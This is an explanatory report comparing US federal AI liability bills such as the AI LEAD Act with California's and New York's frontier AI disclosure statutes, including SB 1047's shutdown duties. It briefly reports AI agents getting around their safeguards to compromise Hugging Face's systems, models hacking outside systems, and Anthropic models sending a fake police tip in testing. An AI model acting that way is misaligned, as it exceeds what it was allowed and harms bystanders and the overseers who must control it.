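# Federal AI liability bills compared with state frontier AI statutes

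## What are the two approaches, and which laws belong to each?

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, and lawmakers have taken two approaches to filling that gap. In Congress, the better-known bills would let people sue the developer of an AI system that injured them. California and New York have instead enacted laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents to the state, or face fines. Both state laws cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", the companies that build such models and take in more than $500 million a year.

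A liability law requires a developer to compensate people its product has harmed. A disclosure law sets rules in advance for how the developer must behave and what it must publish, with fines for breaking them even if nobody was harmed.

The two kinds of law also grew out of different worries. The leading liability bill is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), and its opening findings mention teenagers who died after exchanges with a chatbot. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Senator Dick Durbin previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified about what chatbots had done to their children. The bill covers practically any AI system, however small. California's statute, SB 53, addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures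 more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed in the statute, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Comparing the two approaches on catastrophic risk therefore means judging a bill written largely with chatbots and children in mind on a problem that was not central to its sponsors' case.

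### How a damages suit works

Tort law covers civil wrongs for which one person can make another pay. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, deletes an accounting firm's files, and the firm sues the developer for negligence. The firm has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of reasonable care and breached that duty, for example by skipping a test that a careful company would have run. It also has to prove that it suffered a loss of a kind that courts compensate, that the breach caused the loss, and that the link between them was close enough to count legally (lawyers call this proximate cause).

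The firm need only show that its version is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. If it fails on any of the four points, it gets nothing. If it succeeds on all of them, the court orders the developer to pay the firm a sum meant to put it in the position it would have been in without the harm. A developer can therefore be reckless for years and owe no damages if its recklessness harms no one.

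Under the AI LEAD Act's strict-liability clause, a developer pays for harm from a defective product even if the developer "exercised all possible care" in designing and distributing the product. The plaintiff must still show that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, and that the defect caused the harm. Most of this is already part of American product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for faulty goods and missing warnings. Senator Josh Hawley, the bill's Republican sponsor, promoted the bill in those terms, comparing AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child.

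A defect is harder to identify in a language model that answers a dangerous question the same way it answers harmless ones than in a toy car with a snapped axle. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, regards proving a defect as a significant hurdle for victims. Its model bill would remove that requirement and make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. The AI LEAD Act would impose a weaker form of strict liability.

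People also use the term loosely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a 2025 legal explainer, classifies one clause of New York's original frontier AI bill as "strict liability". The clause banned developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or very large losses. But an unreasonable-risk test is closer to negligence, and a ban backed by fines does not compensate anyone.

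### How a civil penalty differs from damages

A civil penalty is a fine that doesn't require a criminal conviction. The government asks a court to impose it on a company that broke a rule, and the money goes to the government. The statute sets the maximum, which doesn't depend on how much anyone lost. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation.

If a large developer never publishes the safety plan that SB 53 requires, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even if nothing goes wrong. No private person has a claim for damages in that case, because no one has lost anything. If the developer instead publishes everything on time and follows its plan, but its model destroys $200 million worth of a hospital chain's data, it owes no penalty for its paperwork. It may still owe the hospital chain $200 million if the chain can prove its case.

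Damages can also prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them, and the AI LEAD Act's backers rely on this. In a one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee explains that the bill prescribes no particular steps for building an AI system, and that the prospect of liability gives developers the incentive to design and deploy safely. Both approaches therefore try to change what happens before the harm, but they differ over who works out the precautions. Under a liability law the company has to guess what a jury will later think reasonable, while under a disclosure law the legislature says in advance what the company must do, even if (as in California) much of that consists of writing a plan and publishing it.

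### The main measures

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced the oldest of the federal proposals, an outline, on September 8, 2023. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year. The AI LEAD Act followed two years later. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "introduced" on August 3, 2026, and Congress has not enacted it since.

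Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025, the same day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and a set of amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the amending bill, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

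| Measure | Date | Sponsors | Status in December 2026 | Who enforces | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (federal) | September 2023 | Sens. Richard Blumenthal (D) and Josh Hawley (R) | An outline, never law | A new oversight body, victims, possibly state attorneys general | For victims' suits, yes; for licensing, no |
| SB 1047 (California) | 2024 | Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | Dead after the governor's veto | State attorney general | Not always; an imminent threat could be enough |
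| AI LEAD Act (federal) | September 2025 | Sens. Dick Durbin (D) and Josh Hawley (R) | In committee | Victims, the US attorney general, state attorneys general | Yes, except for its ban on liability waivers |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | In force | State attorney general | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025, amended March 2026 | Sen. Andrew Gounardes (D), Assemblymember Alex Bores (D) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | State attorney general, Department of Financial Services | No |

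Under New York's amended RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

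### Where the contrast breaks down

As a first approximation, federal bills address liability and state laws require disclosure. But before California's legislature passed SB 53, it passed SB 1047, a bill much closer to tort law. SB 1047 included a duty to take reasonable care, outside audits and a shutdown requirement, and it failed only because Governor Newsom vetoed it. Had he signed it, California would not look like the leading example of the disclosure approach.

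The federal proposals are just as mixed. The 2023 outline, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have let victims sue under the statute themselves (a private right of action). It would also have required developers of sophisticated models to register with an independent body, which would license them on condition that they tested models before deployment and reported incidents. That is heavier regulation than anything California or New York has enacted. The AI LEAD Act lets the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue alongside victims, and the US attorney general can also seek civil penalties.

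Some members of Congress now want federal versions of the state laws. Steptoe's tracker includes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, enforced by daily fines. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes senators debating a federal duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty uses the central idea of negligence but would have a regulator apply it. The tracker also lists the RISE Act, which would instead grant some developers immunity from civil suits if they met certain conditions.

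Lawmakers have continued to propose liability bills in the meantime. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reported on a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Less than a week later, Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft liability bill. She also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, so she, at least, evidently doesn't see the two approaches as rivals. On the same day that Trahan circulated her draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports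 that they are preparing both kinds of legislation for the new Congress.

### A state liability bill: Vermont's H.792

States can also write liability laws, and most tort law is already state law. The Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026), which Representative Monique Priestley introduced with 17 co-sponsors, is the state example that most resembles the federal bills. Parts of it match the AI LEAD Act almost word for word, including the premise that AI systems are products and a definition of "design" that covers unexpected skills and behaviors. It applied to generative AI and to "high-impact" systems. The high-impact category would have included frontier models because it extended to any system that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to public safety or economic security.

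H.792 was gentler on developers than its federal cousin. It had no strict liability. A developer would pay only if the plaintiff showed a lack of reasonable care in the design, the warnings or an express promise about the product. For a bad design, the plaintiff also had to prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, and that a practical alternative design would have reduced it without spoiling the product for legitimate users. (One clause, read literally, would even have made the plaintiff prove that the developer *had* accounted for foreseeable misuse. This is presumably a drafting slip.)

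Under the bill's safe harbor, a court would have presumed that a product was not defective if the developer had tested and audited the system in line with industry practice, documented that work, reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible, told customers about those risks, and kept a data sheet for the attorney general. The data sheet had to include the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Products likely to reach minors had to meet extra conditions. A plaintiff could still have rebutted the presumption with evidence. H.792 thus offered protection in court for roughly the same practices that SB 53 encourages with fines. The bill also treated violations as unfair and deceptive business acts, which Vermont's attorney general could pursue, and it left existing tort claims alone.

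The Vermont Legislature's record shows that H.792 was referred to the House commerce committee on January 28, 2026, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* still listed that as the last action in July. The legislature had ended its two-year session on May 29, according to Bradley (2026), *Vermont legislature adjourns biennium after passing compromise education reform bill*. BillTrack50's *VT H0341* (2025) lists an earlier Vermont bill on "inherently dangerous" AI systems as dead on that date, and H.792 will have lapsed then too.

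### Why catastrophic risk is a separate test

A law can work well for ordinary injuries and still do little about catastrophes, partly because catastrophes are rare. Product liability works largely by repetition. Faulty toys injure children every year, parents sue, insurers raise premiums, and manufacturers learn how juries treat defects. There is no similar stream of cases for AI-assisted pandemics. A developer could take far too little care for a decade without being sued for it, and the first case might come too late for anyone to learn from it.

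Liability also does not fully deter a developer that could cause more damage than it can pay for, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Imagine a developer with $100 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to the world is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, because a court can take no more than the company has. A safeguard that removed the danger for $500 million a year would cost less than the expected damage it prevented, but more than it saved the company. The AI LEAD Act lets victims turn to the business that deployed the system if the developer is insolvent. This helps when a small startup has folded, but much less when the loss exceeds the two companies' combined assets.

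The victims may also be people who never used the product. In a small-scale example from 2026, OpenAI agents got around their safeguards and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. State lawmakers called the episode a warning shot, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such bystanders have read no warning label and had no chance to choose a safer product. A court may have to decide whether the developer owed them any duty. If a terrorist or a thief was using the model, the court must also decide whether that person's crime breaks the chain of causation back to the developer. The AI LEAD Act's strict-liability clause deals with part of this, since it applies even to claimants who had no contract with the developer. Trahan's draft, the CLAIM Act, would directly make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in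 *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

Disclosure laws avoid these difficulties. The attorney general can sue over a missing safety plan before anyone is harmed, and the company will nearly always be able to pay. But a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and a company can publish a weak safety plan.

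## Who could sue an AI developer under the federal bills, and for what?

People injured by an AI system can already sue its developer under state tort law, and the Trump administration would mostly rely on that law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks both prefer existing liability law to new rules. But it is unclear what existing law requires. Eastland notes that there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent does damage, or on how careful its developer has to be. The main federal hacking statute may not help, because it requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when a program acts alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, cites a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University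 of Houston, that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and current law might hold nobody responsible.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both apply to AI companies. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

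The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) is the most detailed federal bill on who could sue an AI developer and for what. Senate records show that Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, joined Durbin and Hawley as cosponsors in March 2026. The Senate has not voted on the bill, which will lapse unless it is enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What the AI LEAD Act covers

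The U.S. Senate text defines an AI system as any software or tool that can make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, using machine learning or practically any other kind of computation. This definition covers ChatGPT, a bank's credit-scoring formula, and probably a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system, whether for their own use or someone else's. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates one, including for personal use. On a literal reading, that includes a teenager using a chatbot.

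The bill defines "harm" just as broadly. The term covers physical injury, illness, death and damage to property other than the AI product itself, as well as financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. It also covers a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, a phrase presumably written for manipulative chatbots. This goes further than ordinary product liability, where courts generally refuse to compensate someone who has lost only money. Under the bill, an investor who lost their savings because of an AI adviser would have suffered harm even without physical injury or property damage.

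The bill allows suits by an individual, an individual's legal representative, a class of individuals, a state attorney general or the US attorney general, but it doesn't list companies. The heading of the main liability section refers to "harm to business or consumer", but the bill's definition of "person" lists individuals and corporations separately, so a court would probably take "individual" to mean a human being. The damages clause also refers to compensation "on behalf of individuals". A hospital chain whose records a rogue agent had destroyed might therefore have no claim of its own under the bill, though it could still try state law, and an attorney general could ask for "other relief". The omission looks like an oversight. It would matter a great deal in a catastrophe, since much of a billion-dollar loss would probably fall on companies.

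### The four claims

Claimants can hold a developer liable under the bill on four grounds. For each, they must show that the developer's failure or a defect in the product was a proximate cause of the harm.

| Claim | What else the claimant must prove | Can the developer escape by having been careful? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer failed to take reasonable care in the design. For a defective design, also that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger | Yes |
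| Inadequate warning | The developer failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen | Yes |
| Broken express warranty | The developer made a material promise or factual statement about the product, and the product didn't live up to it | No |
| Defective and unreasonably dangerous product | The product had a dangerous defect when the developer sold or distributed it, given how people could foreseeably use or misuse it | No |

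"Design" has an unusually wide meaning here. It includes the choice of training data, training, testing, auditing, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), and any unexpected skills or behaviors in the product. A developer therefore can't defend itself just by saying it never meant its model to be good at breaking into computers. Skipping a test that a careful company would have run also counts as part of the design.

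A careless-design claim is hard to prove mainly because the claimant must show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design at the time of sale, that this design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. For a language model, the alternative may be a filter that blocks certain answers or a different mix of training data, and the claimant will need expensive experts to show that either would have worked. The claimant doesn't have to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but the bill doesn't define that phrase.

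Two rules make a defect easier to prove. The first lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself, without the claimant identifying what went wrong, if such accidents ordinarily result from a defect and this one was not caused solely by something else. An example is a new car whose steering fails on the drive home. It is much less clear which AI accidents qualify, because a chatbot that gives terrible advice may be behaving consistently with its training. Under the second rule, a product that violates an applicable product safety law automatically counts as defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce. If the product complies with the law, the court may take that into account but can still find a defect.

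Neither rule applies to strict liability claims. The inference applies only to careless-design claims, and the rule on breaking safety laws applies only to careless-design and warning claims. Read literally, the bill makes a defect easiest to prove for plaintiffs who must also prove carelessness. On the other hand, strict liability claims don't have to meet the alternative-design requirement. The bill doesn't define "defective condition" for these claims, so lawyers would argue over its meaning for years.

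Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and medical-device law, points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. An item has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its design, as when a single toy has a cracked axle. Copies of a model are normally identical, so this category fits software badly, but a corrupted copy or a botched update would be comparable. A claimant would have to bring those cases as strict-liability claims for a defective product.

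A developer does not have to warn about a risk that is open and obvious to an ordinary user, although the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to someone under 18. To win a warning claim, the claimant must also show that the risk was known or foreseeable when the product "left the developer's control". A model that people use over the internet never fully leaves its developer's control, and the bill has no rule for that situation.

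### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on its website, using a model licensed from a developer. A customer who takes a blood thinner asks whether she can add a common painkiller, and the chatbot tells her she can. She suffers internal bleeding, spends two weeks in hospital and has $90,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

The model counts as an AI system, and her injury and losses both count as harm. She can sue the developer in federal court even though she has never had a contract with it.

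To prove careless design, she might show that the developer marketed its model to pharmacies without testing it on dangerous drug combinations. She could propose an automatic check against a standard database of drug interactions as the alternative design. She would have to persuade the jury that this check was practical when the developer released the model and would have caught this answer. If the developer had advertised that the model checked every answer against such a database, and the model did not, she could also sue for breach of an express warranty.

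The developer will probably point to a line at the bottom of the chat window telling users to consult a doctor. That may defeat her warning claim if the jury thinks the notice was adequate. The notice would help less against the strict-liability claim, where the developer could lose even after taking "all possible care". There the dispute would be over whether the model was defective. The developer could argue that one wrong answer doesn't make a model defective if it answers nearly every question correctly, and the bill doesn't settle whether that is a good defense.

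The pharmacy used the model as the developer intended, so it isn't liable merely for licensing and using it. If the customer sues both companies, the court must drop the pharmacy from the case on request if the developer is also in the case, subject to the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. The pharmacy would be liable as if it were the developer if it deliberately altered the model in a way that changed the model's purpose or function and that the developer hadn't authorized or reasonably anticipated. The same applies if it intentionally misused the model and that misuse caused the harm. If both companies contributed to the harm, the customer can sue either or both for the portion each one caused.

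The pharmacy would also be liable in place of a developer that was bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. It could then try to recover the money from the developer, but it may get very little.

The bill would ban both companies from using terms of service that waive a customer's rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability, and any such terms would have no effect. The same ban would apply to a developer's contracts with the businesses that deploy its systems. The drafters seem to have had in mind clauses that force customers out of court and into private arbitration.

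She has four years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. If her doctors blamed something else and she could not reasonably have learned of the chatbot's mistake until three years later, the four years would start then. For a child, they don't start until the child turns 18. Filing a suit against either company stops the four-year period from running, and the bill sets no outer limit. If she wins, she can recover compensation and reasonable legal fees.

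### What the bill leaves out for frontier AI

This machinery suits the pharmacy customer fairly well. But the AI LEAD Act has almost nothing written specifically for frontier models.

The bill has no compute threshold, so the same duties apply to a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations and a student who sells an app. It doesn't require anyone to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an incident. Poor testing can help a claimant prove careless design, but only after someone has been hurt. The closest thing to an advance duty applies to foreign developers, who must name an American agent to receive legal papers before offering a system in the United States. The US attorney general could ask a court to keep a foreign developer's systems out of the country until it did so. This rule helps people sue foreign developers but does nothing to establish whether their systems are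 dangerous.

The bill doesn't require insurance or a financial reserve, so a developer could still cause far more damage than it could pay for. It allows the US attorney general to seek civil penalties but doesn't give an amount.

The bill's remedies include injunctions, which are court orders to do something or to stop doing it. A court can grant one only for a violation of the sections on developers, deployers and contract waivers, and a developer or deployer isn't liable under those sections until a product has harmed a claimant. If the attorney general learned that a model could guide a novice through building a biological weapon, the bill would provide no way to stop its release. An injunction might prevent a second injury after the first.

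The strict-liability claim and the alternative-design test both depend on the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", but frontier models can do harm before their developers have sold them to anyone. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. If an unreleased model injured a stranger in that way, its developer would have a decent argument that strict liability didn't apply. The stranger would then have to prove carelessness, and might struggle to fit even that claim into rules written around a sale.

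A developer that releases its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and alter it could still face strict liability under the bill for harm done with an altered version. The bill exempts developers from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but a change doesn't count as one if the developer should reasonably have anticipated it. People routinely strip the safeguards out of downloadable models, so a developer could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect a terrorist group to do the same. The strict-liability claim also expressly covers foreseeable misuse. The victims would still have to prove a defect and a close enough causal link, but the developer couldn't end the case just by blaming the people who tampered with its model.

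### Licensing and lawsuits together

The short outline that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 would have filled most of these gaps. It proposed licensing for sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and for systems with high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The oversight body could have audited applicants, and license holders would have needed programs for risk management, data governance, testing, and incident reporting.

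In addition to licensing, the outline called for Congress to let both the oversight body and private victims take legal action against companies whose systems breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognize. It didn't specify what a victim would have to prove, whether the developer's care would be a defense, or how damages would work, so it can't be compared with the AI LEAD Act claim by claim. However, the licensing regulator could have kept a dangerous model off the market, which no plaintiff under the AI LEAD Act could do.

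The two halves of the outline are now in separate bills. Durbin and Hawley's bill covers lawsuits. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call, these could include loss of control over a system and a foreign adversary turning one into a weapon. Hawley, at least, is therefore not relying on liability alone to address catastrophic risk.

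### Section 230

Under the 2023 outline, Congress would also clarify that Section 230 doesn't protect AI companies. The central rule of Section 230, part of a 1996 law, is that an online service isn't legally the publisher of information somebody else provides. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor on a forum, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not the forum.

This rule fits chatbots poorly because it doesn't protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information, and the developer's own system composes a chatbot's answers. A developer could still argue that its model was only passing on what others had written, most plausibly when it summarizes web pages. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023 to close off that argument. It would have removed the immunity for claims about a service's use or provision of generative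 AI. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and it died at the end of that Congress.

The bill removed a possible defense but created no new right to sue, so a victim would still have needed to claim under some other law. The AI LEAD Act creates claims but doesn't mention Section 230, so a developer could still try that defense. The defense probably matters less for catastrophic risk than for harmful chatbot conversations, because Section 230 is about who published what. When an agent breaks into a hospital's network, the victims are complaining about what the agent did.

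Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, combined both ideas in a March 2026 discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. It would make developers and deployers liable and give them a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The law firm sees this as a move toward product liability. The draft would also phase out Section 230 for ordinary websites as well as AI companies. PYMNTS reports that it would require outside audits of AI systems to prevent discrimination over political affiliation, so an auditor could complete one without checking whether the model was dangerous.

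### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Liability law can also shield developers from lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes ordinary tort liability as a "stick" and immunity as a "carrot" that a legislature can offer to companies that accept audits or disclose more. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed immunity of this kind in June 2025 with the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act.

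The bill deals with professionals who use AI at work. If a doctor relied on a diagnostic system that missed a tumor, the doctor would remain responsible to the patient, as The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* (2025) explains, while the developer would be immune from suit if it had met the bill's disclosure conditions. PYMNTS reports that these include publishing the system's key design specifications and a model card, a document that typically sets out what a model is for, how it performs and where it fails. The reasoning is that a professional who knows a tool's limits is well placed to catch its mistakes. The bill would not protect developers who act recklessly or engage in misconduct, and it excludes self-driving vehicles.

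The RISE Act resembles the state disclosure laws, but it rewards disclosure with immunity instead of fining developers who don't disclose. The big difference is that a developer can keep its specifications secret if it accepts the risk of being sued without immunity, whereas a large frontier developer in California has to publish its safety plan. The Act has little bearing on catastrophes because its immunity covers use by licensed professionals. It wouldn't shield a developer whose model had helped a terrorist, and it gives developers no particular reason to study that danger.

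The Trump administration's preference for existing liability law is hard to reconcile with this approach. If lawsuits are supposed to keep AI companies careful, every grant of immunity weakens that incentive, and a model card would have to make up for the loss.

### The agent bills of autumn 2026

Two new proposals focused on AI agents after several developers disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. Hawley announced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy on September 29, 2026. According to Roll Call, the plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

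Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. Stanciuc describes the bill's test differently, as a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds closer to negligence. A developer that carelessly failed to notice that its agent was good at hacking might escape liability under a recklessness test but not under a reasonableness test.

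Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would go further by holding developers responsible for harm done by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care, as Stanciuc reports. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the discussion draft on October 7, 2026. Its full name is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would also help third parties, so it amounts to strict liability designed to protect bystanders, who are the most likely victims of an agent that escapes control.

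How much the CLAIM Act improves on the AI LEAD Act would depend on whether the victim still had to prove a defect. If an agent wrecked a company's servers, the company could win by showing what the agent did and what the damage cost, unless it also had to prove a defect, in which case it would face much the same argument as the pharmacy customer. Because the CLAIM Act focuses on agents, it also might not cover a model that writes instructions for making a pathogen and leaves a human to follow them, since that may not count as an agent causing harm.

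### Objections to the liability bills

The most common political objection is that liability will slow American companies down. At the September 2026 hearing, Senator Rick Scott stressed staying competitive with China in AI, and Senator Joni Ernst said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind. Both were speaking about AI policy generally, not about any clause of the AI LEAD Act. Hawley answered that AI agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should pay for the damage.

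The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act had already given a similar reply. In the Senate Judiciary Committee announcement, Durbin told companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly". The AI company Bria praised the bill for "creating clear, transparent standards for responsible development", but the bill contains no such standards, and the committee says that it prescribes no development steps. According to its findings, the bill would give developers certainty. But juries would have to decide what "reasonable care" and "defective" mean for a language model, and until enough of them had done so, developers would have to guess what the law required.

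The worry about innovation seems better founded for small developers than for large ones. A frontier company can afford lawyers and can probably absorb an occasional judgment, but the student with the racehorse app can't, and the bill makes no allowance for size. SB 53 avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for large frontier developers. Congress could add a similar revenue threshold to the strict-liability claim without losing much protection against catastrophic risk, since few small companies can train a frontier model.

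Bexis objects to the bill's findings, which state as fact that teenagers died after a chatbot exploited them. In December 2025 no court had yet decided whether a chatbot company was liable, and Bexis thinks it unwise to base a federal framework on unproven claims. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it has little practical effect because a claimant under the bill would still have to prove their own case.

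A more serious difficulty is that the bill would let anyone sue after enactment over an injury that happened before it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this could raise problems of due process and fairness. The sponsors don't appear to have answered this concern. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, restates the rule without defending it.

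The courts might well accept the bill's application to past conduct, at least for compensation. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume a new law doesn't attach new consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and this bill is very clear. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Court allowed Congress to make coal companies pay for the lung disease of miners who had left the industry before the law passed. The Court struck down a later coal law as applied to one company in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), but that law reached back several decades and the justices in the majority couldn't agree on a reason. Civil penalties for past conduct would be more vulnerable than compensation because they look more like punishment.

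The fairness objection is harder to answer. A developer can't now test a model before its release in 2024, so liability for that model's past harm won't make it safer. But the rule would give a federal claim to families who were hurt before Congress acted, perhaps including the parents who testified at Durbin's hearing. Congress could keep that benefit and meet much of the objection by applying the negligence claims to past injuries and strict liability only to future ones. Developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under state law, so they would have little reason to complain that the negligence claims surprised them.

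## What did California's vetoed SB 1047 demand of developers?

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care even before they began training a model. Under the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, a developer's failure to take such care would matter in court only after its product had hurt someone. The state attorney general would have enforced SB 1047's duty. The Assembly passed the final text on August 28, 2024, and the Senate followed a day later by 29 votes to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

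### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", those trained using more than 10^26 operations, with computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model would have taken on the same duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million on them.

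From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, but it couldn't have changed the dollar figures, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. The bill had no revenue test, so a startup that raised enough for one huge training run would have had the same duties as Google. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models at the time used about a tenth of the threshold, so the bill was aimed at models that didn't exist yet.

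"Critical harm" meant any of four things:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- losses on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
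- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The third item avoids the problem of proving a program's intent. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties".

The bill also covered a model that "materially enabled" the harm, even if a terrorist was involved. It excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill would still have covered a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a usable weapon, because an ordinary person couldn't do that.

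### What a developer had to do

Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy of the model under its control. This requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

SB 1047's central document was a written safety and security protocol. It would have had to describe the developer's protections, testing procedure and conditions for shutting down the model in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The developer would also have had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year and publish a redacted copy.

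A second set of duties applied before release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

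These duties also covered internal use, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that kept a model private but used it to write its own software would have had to do the assessment first. The AI LEAD Act's strict-liability claim might not cover that model.

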